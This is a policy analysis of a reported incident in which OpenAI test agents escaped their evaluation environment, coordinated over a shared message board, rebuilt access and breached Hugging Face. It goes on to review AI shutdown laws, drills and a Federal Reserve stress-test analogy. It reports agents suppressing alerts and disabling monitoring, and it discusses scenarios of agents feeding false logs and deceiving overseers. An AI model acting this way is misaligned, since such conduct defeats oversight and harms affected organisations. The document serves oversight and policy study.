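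Hugging Face's response time is also uncertain, because "earlier this week" does not give the hour of detection. About 58 hours passed between the first extraction of its data and the last agent action it recovered. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. The defenders were therefore responding before the last action, and containment cannot be dated to a single moment.

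### Why the warnings did not reach the people in charge

At least two groups at OpenAI had worked out before July 5 that agents were using a shared server to exchange messages and move around the network: the team that saw the message board in late May and the on-call staff who handled the June 27 alert. Yet OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for the July 5 response.

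OpenAI has not explained whom those employees told, or why the information went no further. Its report gives the general explanation that strange behavior by agents does not always fit the usual categories of "safety" or "security" incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. This seems plausible. A researcher who finds agents leaving each other notes may treat them as a curiosity about the model, and a security engineer who finds a hijacked server may simply repair it. The evaluation also asks models to break into software, so staff could easily have assumed that suspicious network activity was part of the test.

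The July 5 responders repaired the server by taking it offline, revoking the agents' credentials, blocking the route the agents had used and bringing a rebuilt version into service. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. The evaluations resumed two days later, and within about a day agents were back on the internet. Whoever approved the restart was probably judging whether the server was safe, but it mattered more whether the models were safe. The evidence on that included six weeks of unauthorised internet access that the leaders didn't know about or didn't understand.

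Better internal communication might not have prevented the intrusion. The on-call staff on June 27 knew about the message board and still thought the evaluation could continue. If they had called the head of security, he or she might have agreed, because OpenAI had no settled rule about what such behavior meant or who should act on it.

Automated monitoring might have helped. OpenAI already used software to read its models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before acting) in many training runs and most of its internal coding, but not in these evaluations.

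### What OpenAI changed, and its answer to critics

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing incident response plan. The procedure will specify which behaviors staff must escalate, by severity, and which teams must join the response. It will also specify who may pause or end an activity, who coordinates notifying affected parties, and who approves a restart. Each of these provisions addresses something that went wrong between May and July.

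The company has also extended chain-of-thought monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training through rewards) and all evaluations in which the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. The 30-minute pause rule described earlier relies on these monitors, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing. If both steps happen on time, a severe case should lead to a pause within about an hour, compared with more than five and a half hours on July 19.

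In August, OpenAI was still developing some of the tools it would need to stop evaluations reliably. One would let responders halt evaluations across the whole company by type of work, type of agent or task. Another would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responded to the alert. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without any human decision.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring, if it had been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but OpenAI made the estimate after the incident, which it had used to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behavior, so this is a declared capability. A page achieves nothing if the person who receives it decides, as on June 27, that the run can continue. The monitoring may also be vulnerable. In October OpenAI reported that agents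 deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites this finding in a lawsuit described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

OpenAI has partly conceded that its response was slow. In the technical report, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post it published the same day, it used "should" instead of "could". It has been less critical of its conduct on July 19, when by its account it stopped the evaluations "shortly after investigating the initial alert".

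*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that OpenAI missed multiple chances to spot the activity. Bonta's lawsuit, filed on November 16, alleges that the company ignored warning signs. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27. If those figures are right, OpenAI gave no public notice of most such incidents, so the delay before notice can't be measured for them.

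OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied to Boone that the suit appears to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He cited the published reports and the stronger safeguards as evidence of an "extensive and transparent effort". He has a point about the other labs. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. This makes the incident a more useful guide to what regulators should test, though it does little to excuse the decision of June 27.

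### What an order to stop would have missed

If a regulator had run a drill at OpenAI on July 1 and begun by ordering the company to stop its internal research model, the staff would have known immediately which model was dangerous and that it had to stop. The drill might have revealed that the list of running versions was incomplete, which would have been valuable. But OpenAI could have passed with an excellent stop time while the real problem continued. Its on-call staff had looked at that problem four days earlier and left it running.

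To test detection and attribution, a regulator has to start by giving the company evidence and letting it decide what the evidence means. The regulator could place a harmless imitation of the June 27 alert in the monitoring system, then time how long it takes for someone who can stop the evaluation to hear about it. The drill would take some of the responders' attention, and somebody would have to make sure they didn't mistake a real alert for part of it.

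To test attribution, the regulator could give the developer logs from an invented victim and ask whether its models were responsible. OpenAI faced a similar question on July 17, when it contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion and asked only about its own data. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI server. It is unknown whether Hugging Face had found the name by July 17, but if it had, the companies could have connected the intrusion to OpenAI three days sooner by sharing more that day.

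The timing of the test also matters. OpenAI's alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, the last at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. The agents also moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Three alerts are too few to show that weekends slowed OpenAI down, but a drill held on a weekday afternoon would not test whether they do.

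## What AI laws require on shutdown, and the exercises held so far

No AI law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to require developers of general-purpose models to practise a shutdown or prove in advance that they could carry one out. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, called this a gap when he endorsed a bill to close it, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill would require a working switch, but it would oblige officials to check the switch only after they have ordered a company to use it.

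The table shows whether each law or proposal would require a developer to be able to stop or roll back a model, whether the developer would have to show this in a live drill, and who would check.

| Law or proposal | Able to stop or roll back? | Live drill? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Stop only | No | Outside auditors |
| California SB 53 (in force) | No express duty | No | State agencies, mostly from companies' own documents and reports |
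| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No express duty | No | An office in the state's financial regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | No express duty | No | Outside auditors, yearly from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Stop, for "high-risk" systems; the European Commission can order the withdrawal of a general-purpose model | No | The Commission, for general-purpose models |
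| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Stop; roll back only if the agency's rules add it | No | Homeland Security, after an emergency order |
| California's recommendations of November 2026 | Stop | Unclear | Independent verifiers and the state |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government could order a stop | Unclear | Outside evaluators |

### State laws and the EU's rules

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature), which would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a large model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions that the developer controlled. The bill also provided for third-party audits, according to a California Assembly analysis. An auditor might have asked for a demonstration, but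 the bill didn't require one, and "promptly" was its only time limit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has no shutdown duty. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Many already had something similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies. The law made this voluntary practice compulsory, but a company can still comply by describing a procedure it has never tried. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury,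 according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53's approach, which lets companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them while government bodies verify the claims. The approach responds to a dilemma: policymakers who regulate early may entrench rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. That is a reasonable argument against prescribing how a shutdown switch should work, but a weaker one against drills, because a drill leaves the design to the company. Drills also produce the kind of evidence the law is meant to generate, and without them the best evidence about shutdown comes from incidents.

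SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the same report. New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and puts oversight in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Those audits could become a way to check whether developers can shut down their models. But an auditor who checks a company against its own framework will look for a shutdown mechanism only if the framework promises one, and might accept a written procedure as proof.

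The EU's AI Act mentions a stop button only for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. People who oversee these systems must be able to interrupt them so that they halt safely. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must instead assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Such testing gives little information about whether the developer's staff could stop the model.

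The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, also lists withdrawal and recall among the responses to an unacceptable risk. A developer could therefore receive an order much like the one Anthropic received in June without anyone having checked that it could comply. The Commission's power to run its own evaluations of models is the closest thing to a legal basis for a drill. An official might argue that this power covers testing a shutdown, though it seems intended for studying what a model can do.

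*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American and international rules repeatedly include written safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessments, all of which a company can complete with documents alone.

### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face intrusion. But the draft is dated July 13, so they had probably written most of it before they knew about the incident.

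The bill applies to companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The model must also have needed computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the law would not cover a new model until the year after it had earned enough. Fable 5, for example, had been public for three days when Anthropic withdrew it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could fix this when it updates the definitions, which the bill would require it to do by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

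**What the company must be able to do.** Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to issue rules requiring each company to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop inference, which is the computing of the model's replies
- terminate users' access
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department has identified as a risk
- shut the model down.

The bill sensibly lists inference separately from access, so a company couldn't comply just by closing its gateway while the servers behind it finished their work. However, it sets no deadline for stopping. A cloud reseller that earns enough from a model might count as a covered company itself, but no clause expressly requires the developer's shutdown switch to work on the reseller's machines.

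**Rollback.** The bill requires CISA to consider a list of graduated measures when it writes the rules. These include slowing the model down, disabling some of its abilities, and moving an operation that depends on it to "a backup system or an earlier version". CISA could consider rollback and leave it out. The bill calls the list a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which closely echoes the title and scheme of O'Brien and colleagues' paper. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) summarises the required ability as being able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", but the bill only requires CISA to consider throttling a whole model.

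CISA's deadline for publishing voluntary standards on shutting models down would be 90 days after the deadline for the rules. Companies might therefore have to build the switch before seeing the government's advice on how to build it.

**Emergency orders.** If the department determines that a covered incident has occurred, it may order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must then preserve the model's weights and records, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. It has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

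This would settle part of the June dispute between Anthropic and the White House, because a company would have to comply first and argue afterwards. But the department probably couldn't have used the bill against Fable 5, because a jailbreak that someone might exploit later is not a covered incident. A covered incident involves a model that resists shutdown, hides its actions from monitoring, pursues goals its developer did not intend, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct.

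Once the company confirms that it has complied, CISA must verify this through an audit, telemetry (data that the systems send automatically), an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This is the strongest verification requirement in any American proposal whose detailed terms are public. But it comes too late to prevent a failure, because officials would discover that the switch doesn't work only during the emergency it was built for.

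CISA could try to write a drill into its rules by arguing that nobody can "maintain" an ability without testing it. A company might reply that Congress provided for verification after an emergency order and could have provided for it earlier. I think CISA has the better argument, because a rule that requires an ability usually implies some way to check for it. But a company facing an expensive drill would have good reason to sue, and adding one sentence to the bill would avoid the dispute.

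**Penalties.** The department could fine a company up to $2 million a day for a violation, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, the larger fine is about fifteen times its average daily revenue from the model. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so paying the fine for a few days might cost it less than withdrawing its main product. The department could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene.

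The bill makes an exception for trivial violations, and for violations caused by "a technical defect", if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. It doesn't define a technical defect. The exception covers the whole section, including emergency orders. If a company received an emergency order and found that its shutdown command failed at one data center, it could call this a technical defect, repair it three weeks later and argue that it owes nothing.

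A court might well reject that argument. Even so, the 30-day grace period begins when a company discovers a fault, so a company that never tests its switch uses none of it. The exception would do more good if it applied only to faults found in a test, because companies would then have a reason to look for them.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill excludes from its covered incidents anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that OpenAI's July incident began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties. OpenAI might therefore have had nothing to report under the bill, even though it has been named as the answer to such incidents. The testing exclusion arguably doesn't apply, however, because the bill defines red-teaming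 as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs.

The exclusion would also apply to drills, because they are structured testing. If a model interfered with a shutdown during a drill, the company would not have to report it as an incident, even though few results would be more alarming.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) objects to a mandatory switch, describing the idea as inspired by science fiction in which a rogue AI changes the passwords on its servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. A practical worry is that a command that can stop a widely used model everywhere is valuable to an attacker, and a drill gives more people a chance to learn how it works. This is a reason to authenticate orders carefully, but it does not show that companies would be safer with an untested switch.

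In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Broadband Breakfast described the same provisions as in July, with no amended version. House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year. He was also drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, which might be a better fit for a drill requirement.

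### California's new plan and the other federal bills

In September 2026, two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom ordered a panel of experts to consider a shutoff for dangerous models, though the order did not require a shutoff, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reported. The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, were to require companies to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models and to let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

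"Verified" could mean that an inspector read the protocol and confirmed that it covers every place where the model runs, that an engineer inspected the software and concluded that the command should work, or that an observer timed an actual shutdown. A protocol is a written procedure, so the easiest way to verify it is to read it, and the announcement doesn't rule that out.

Other parts of the plan leave room for a live drill. The recommendations call for independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and use. California has also passed laws to set up independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, so there may soon be people who could observe a drill. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates responses to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, was among those consulted. If legislators want a live drill, they should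 say so in the statute, because otherwise companies can reasonably prefer the paper version.

U.S. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate threat. Maloy wanted companies to show that they had "done their homework" before wide release, and outsiders to check the work. Such a review could include a shutdown drill, but neither Jacobs nor Maloy mentioned one.

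*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft with two other bills. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. As introduced, *The Frontier Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) includes "evading control" of the developer among the risks it covers, but a company can describe its remedy for a risk in a document without demonstrating it.

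The evaluations in these bills seem meant mainly to test what a model can do, but a regulator with the power to evaluate models would also be in a good position to measure how well a company can stop one. This is especially true under the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of that bill's measures would not start for 18 months. Auditors may arrive sooner, because a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

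Whether a state could require drills on its own depends on how far Congress preempts state law. Broadband Breakfast reported that the FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas including third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would keep state laws that protect the public better than the federal one. Under that version, California could presumably require a live drill even if federal law did not.

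### Why cutting the power is a weak backstop

If a company can't or won't stop its model, officials might think of cutting the electricity. Colgan, a political scientist at Brown University, and three colleagues examined this option in October 2026. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power quickly within existing law, even if they agreed that an AI system had escaped its operator's control. Colgan and colleagues treat electricity as the last of six steps, each of which can fail:

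| Step | Who must act | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds accounts that no human knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
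| Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Cut the facility's network links | Internet and network companies | Officials miss one of many connections |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The paper's scenario shows how the first three steps could fail together. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model for private use, adapts it into an agent for hacking work and runs it on rented space in a shared data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring detects nothing. The developer can't help because the license gives it no operational control over the adapted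 agent or the hardware.

The Kill Switch Act might not help in this case either. The developer doesn't run the agent, and a mid-sized firm that does may earn far less than $500 million from it. Even a successful drill at the developer's headquarters wouldn't test whether the agent could be shut down.

Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force a shutdown in such a case is to go through the courts. That takes time, and officials would still have to find the right building. Running a model needs much less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the well-known training clusters. Their analysis covers only agents that can't quickly move elsewhere. If an agent can copy itself to new machines faster than officials can find it and issue an order, shutting down the machines it runs on probably won't work.

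They also reject the assumption that the earlier steps fail independently. A capable system could deceive the people who would order a shutdown, falsify the monitoring data and compromise the computers that carry out the command, so several safeguards might fail at once. This limits what drills with well-behaved models can show.

They find that current policy proposals concentrate on who may decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. This criticism applies well beyond electricity. The Kill Switch Act is a partial exception because it lists what the switch must do, but it covers how to issue and appeal an order in much more detail than how to find out whether the order would work.

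### The exercises held so far

Most public exercises on AI emergencies have been tabletop exercises, and the best-documented ones tested how governments and companies communicate and make decisions. CISA, the agency that would write the Kill Switch Act's rules, ran two in 2024. In June, more than 50 specialists from government and industry met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, to discuss a simulated security incident involving an AI system. In September, Scale AI hosted the second in San Francisco, about a simulated incident in the financial sector.

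The main product of the exercises was a playbook, which CISA published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about AI security incidents. That would have been useful to OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026, when each had part of the explanation. But the exercises covered attacks on AI systems and how to share information about them, and nobody touched a working system, so they provide little evidence about whether a developer could stop a model.

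RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran three more exercises, with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the format. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' own government had backed and funded, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an open-weight model with similar abilities and few safeguards.

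Officials could press the developer to act in the first round but not in the second. Even in the first, acting against a company the state had funded meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. A regulator that runs shutdown drills could face the same conflict, because a government may not want to report a failure by a developer it has promoted as its national champion.

The officials also lost time deciding whether the attacks were a national crisis or a more routine problem. They wanted governments to agree in advance on what would trigger an emergency response. Colgan and colleagues cite the same problem as one reason a shutdown might come too late. The argument on the day of Anthropic's withdrawal suggests that it also arises outside exercises.

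Officials also had no independent way to judge the model's risks and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. They wanted their own technical staff and regular information from developers. With at most 60 participants across three countries, the exercises can't show how governments in general would behave, and the officials didn't handle a working system. But the exercises are good at exposing questions that officials hadn't settled.

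Axios reported on October 9, 2026, that AI companies have held their own "day after" rehearsals. These can teach staff whom to call and what to decide, and a company may be more open about its failures when no regulator is present. But without a regulator there, outsiders learn little, and a company that says its rehearsal went well has claimed a capability without demonstrating it to them. Outsiders tested working systems at least once in 2026. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, METR reported gaps in the monitoring that OpenAI had been using on its own agents.

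## The Federal Reserve's stress test and the dispute over secrecy

A regulator that ran a live shutdown drill would have to decide how much to tell the developer beforehand. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, has faced much the same decision with its bank stress test since 2009. On September 30, 2026, the Fed decided to tell banks far more than before. One of its seven governors voted against the change because he expects banks to use the information to look safer than they are.

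### From a scenario to a capital requirement

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposed rule, describes how the test works. The Fed begins by setting the paths of 28 variables in a severe recession. In the 2026 scenario, which the Federal Reserve (2026) published in February, US unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent, and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock and the default of whichever trading partner would cost them most.

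The Fed then collects data from each bank, including details of its loans and securities. Banks have little to gain from reporting badly, because if a bank's figures for part of its business are too poor to use, the Fed instead assigns a high loss rate, such as the 90th percentile of its projections for other banks.

Next, the Fed runs the scenario and the data through 21 models of its own. One projects losses on credit cards, another projects losses on commercial property, and others project the income that offsets the losses. Many are regressions, which use the past relationship between the economy and a type of loss to project that loss in the scenario. Together, the 21 models estimate each bank's capital over nine quarters. The Fed assumes each bank's balance sheet stays the same size throughout, so a bank can't pass by planning to stop lending in the recession.

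The main result is the common equity tier 1 ratio, which is roughly the shareholders' money divided by the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The Fed uses the fall in this ratio to set a requirement called the stress capital buffer:

*Buffer = (starting ratio − lowest projected ratio) + (four quarters of planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)*

The buffer is at least 2.5 percent, on top of a 4.5 percent minimum that applies to every bank, according to Particle.news' *Fed Sets Final Bank-by-Bank Capital Requirements Effective Oct. 1*. The largest banks also have a surcharge.

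Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and $60 billion of common equity, a ratio of 12 percent. By the worst quarter of the scenario, it has lost $35 billion and earned $20 billion. Ignoring tax, its equity is down to $45 billion, or 9 percent, a drop of 3 percentage points. The bank also plans to pay $2.5 billion in dividends over four quarters, or 0.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The drop and the dividends add up to a buffer of 3.5 percent. Adding the 4.5 percent minimum gives a requirement of 8 percent, or $40 billion.

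This bank has $20 billion to spare. If its equity fell below $40 billion, the rules would limit its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. Each tenth of a percentage point added to the buffer requires another $500 million of equity, so banks care a great deal about the details of the Fed's equations.

The Federal Reserve (2026) announced in June that, in its 2026 test, the 32 banks together lost more than $708 billion and their capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the fall in the ratio was the smallest since the Fed reformed the test in 2020.

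### Three things the Fed could keep secret

The Fed has treated the scenario, the models and the results differently.

The Federal Reserve has kept the scenario secret only for a time. Under the rules that applied until the reform, it published the scenario by February 15 but tested the balance sheet that each bank had on the previous December 31. Banks therefore learned the details of the recession too late to sell the loans that would do badly in it. For the market shock, the Fed also hid the date. Each year it picked a day, applied the shock to whatever the banks held on that day, and typically told them the date about two weeks afterward. A bank that knew the date in advance could have held safer positions just for that day.

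The Fed kept its models secret for longer than its scenarios, and for a different reason. Each scenario is used for one year, but the models' equations change slowly, so a bank that knew them could use them to plan its business for several years.

Congress requires the Fed to publish a summary of the results. Investors can use it to see which banks are weak. It reveals little about how to pass, although a bank could learn something about the Fed's models by comparing its own results from year to year.

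### What the Fed disclosed before 2025

The Fed published results for each of the 19 banks in its first big stress test in May 2009, when investors doubted that the banks would survive the financial crisis. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act required the Fed to run the test every year. In 2013, the Fed explained how it designs scenarios. It starts with a path for unemployment, sets the other variables to match, and may add a risk that seems pressing at the time. In 2019, it added a formula for house prices.

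Until 2019, banks could read about the Fed's stress test models only in an appendix to the annual results. The Fed then began to publish the models' structure and main variables, along with some models' estimated loss rates for hypothetical loan portfolios. A bank could use these to roughly estimate its own result, but could not calculate it exactly because the Fed had not released the full equations.

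In 2020, the Fed introduced the stress capital buffer, which made the output of the secret equations a direct part of each bank's legal capital requirement.

### The lawsuit and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

On December 23, 2024, the Fed announced it would seek public comment on its models and scenarios. Trade groups representing JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and other banks sued it that month anyway, demanding more transparency and a say in the rules. Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, later complained that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

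In April 2025, the Fed proposed averaging each bank's stress test results over two years. In October, it voted 6–1 to propose the rest of the reform, according to GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*. The Fed released the models' equations and coefficients with the proposal, so banks had them before the Fed had decided whether to make disclosure permanent.

On February 4, 2026, the Fed completed the 2026 scenarios, which were substantially similar to the October drafts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). The Fed also voted to keep every bank's existing capital buffer until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments. The 2026 test therefore went ahead without affecting any bank's capital requirement.

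The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the final rules on September 30. The vote was again 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules are largely the same as the 2025 proposals, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The details in the table come from the proposals.

| | Before the reform | After it |
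|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Final version by February 15, after the Fed had fixed the balance sheets it would test | A draft by October 15 for at least 30 days of comment, then a final version by February 15 |
| Models | Structure, main variables and some sample loss rates | Equations, coefficients and reasons every year, with public comment before any material change |
| Results | Published for each bank by the end of June | The same, and the Fed may give each bank more detail about its own result |

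Showing banks a draft scenario in October would have let them prepare for a test of their December balance sheets, so the Fed proposed testing their September 30 balance sheets instead. The scenario would stay secret until after that date, but the figures would be three months older.

The new date doesn't fully solve the problem, because the Fed also published guides to how it will set most of the variables. In the usual case, for example, the dollar gains 15 percent against the euro, and the Fed can move that figure up or down by up to 10 points. If the dollar has already gained 5 percent over the past year, the Fed would use 10 percent instead. A bank can apply these rules in August and roughly predict the October draft. The Fed conceded that banks could anticipate the paths of key variables.

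Banks with large trading books will face two market shocks every year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. This should make it harder for a bank to protect itself cheaply, since a position that gains in one shock may lose in the other. The Fed also proposed to test the positions banks hold on a date chosen from a full year instead of five months, and always before it publishes the draft.

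Averaging starts in 2028. If the invented bank's ratio fell by 3 points in two successive tests and by 2 points in the next, its buffer would drop by half a point instead of a full point. The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in requirements by about half without materially changing the overall level of capital.

### The case for openness

SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms and banks, and other groups wrote to the Fed that its stress-test models and scenarios impose binding requirements with the force of law. They argue that the Constitution's Due Process Clause and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, therefore both require the Fed to publish the models and scenarios and invite comments. It is easy to sympathise with a bank that has to hold another $500 million because of an equation it can't see. The argument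 depends on the test setting a requirement, however, so it is much weaker against a secret test that only informs supervisors.

Openness may also help the Fed find its mistakes. Its staff built 21 complicated models, and academics, analysts and banks might notice faults that the staff missed. The Fed cites an appeal that Goldman Sachs won in 2024, which involved feedback on how the Fed models banks' income. That case suggests that outsiders find things worth correcting, though Goldman did so under the old rules.

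The number of outsiders who comment may be small. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* counts only five comments. Comments on the wider reform did have some effect. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that Bowman pointed to two new provisions that came from them.

Banks also want to know their capital requirements in advance. Hintze (2026) reports that the 2024 lawsuit blamed the Fed's opaque models for volatile results. The Fed expects banks that can forecast their requirements to plan better and perhaps lend more. This is plausible, but averaging results also makes requirements steadier, and the Fed could have introduced it without publishing its models.

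The Fed also says that investors will be able to judge banks' risks better, and that the public will have less reason to suspect officials of adjusting the models to get the result they wanted. Bowman supports the reform for reasons like these, as did Randal Quarles, vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021.

### The case for secrecy

Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, cast the vote against the final rules. He had set out ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). The best known is that banks will game the test.

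A bank's analysts might expect a certain kind of property loan to lose 8 percent of its value in the scenario, while the published equations imply a loss of 4 percent. The bank could then sell other loans and buy these, which would maintain or improve its test result while increasing its real risk. Barr also expects banks to make their balance sheets look safer for the test date and to buy temporary hedges (positions that gain when others lose) that they could not keep in a real crisis.

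The Fed accepts much of this. Its proposal lists gaming among the drawbacks of disclosure and cites research on banks that temporarily cut the exposures the test treats harshly. The Fed concluded that the benefits justify these drawbacks but, as Barr pointed out, did not try to estimate how far gaming would lower capital. Both sides expect gaming to lower capital, but neither gave a figure.

A related worry is that banks will copy the Fed's models. If the Fed's equations determine how much capital a bank needs, the bank has less reason to develop good models of its own. Barr and the Fed both call the result a "model monoculture". Banks would come to miss the same risks as the Fed, and might crowd into the same assets because the models project low losses for them. If those assets did badly, many large banks would lose money at once, which could harm the financial system more than gaming by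 a single bank.

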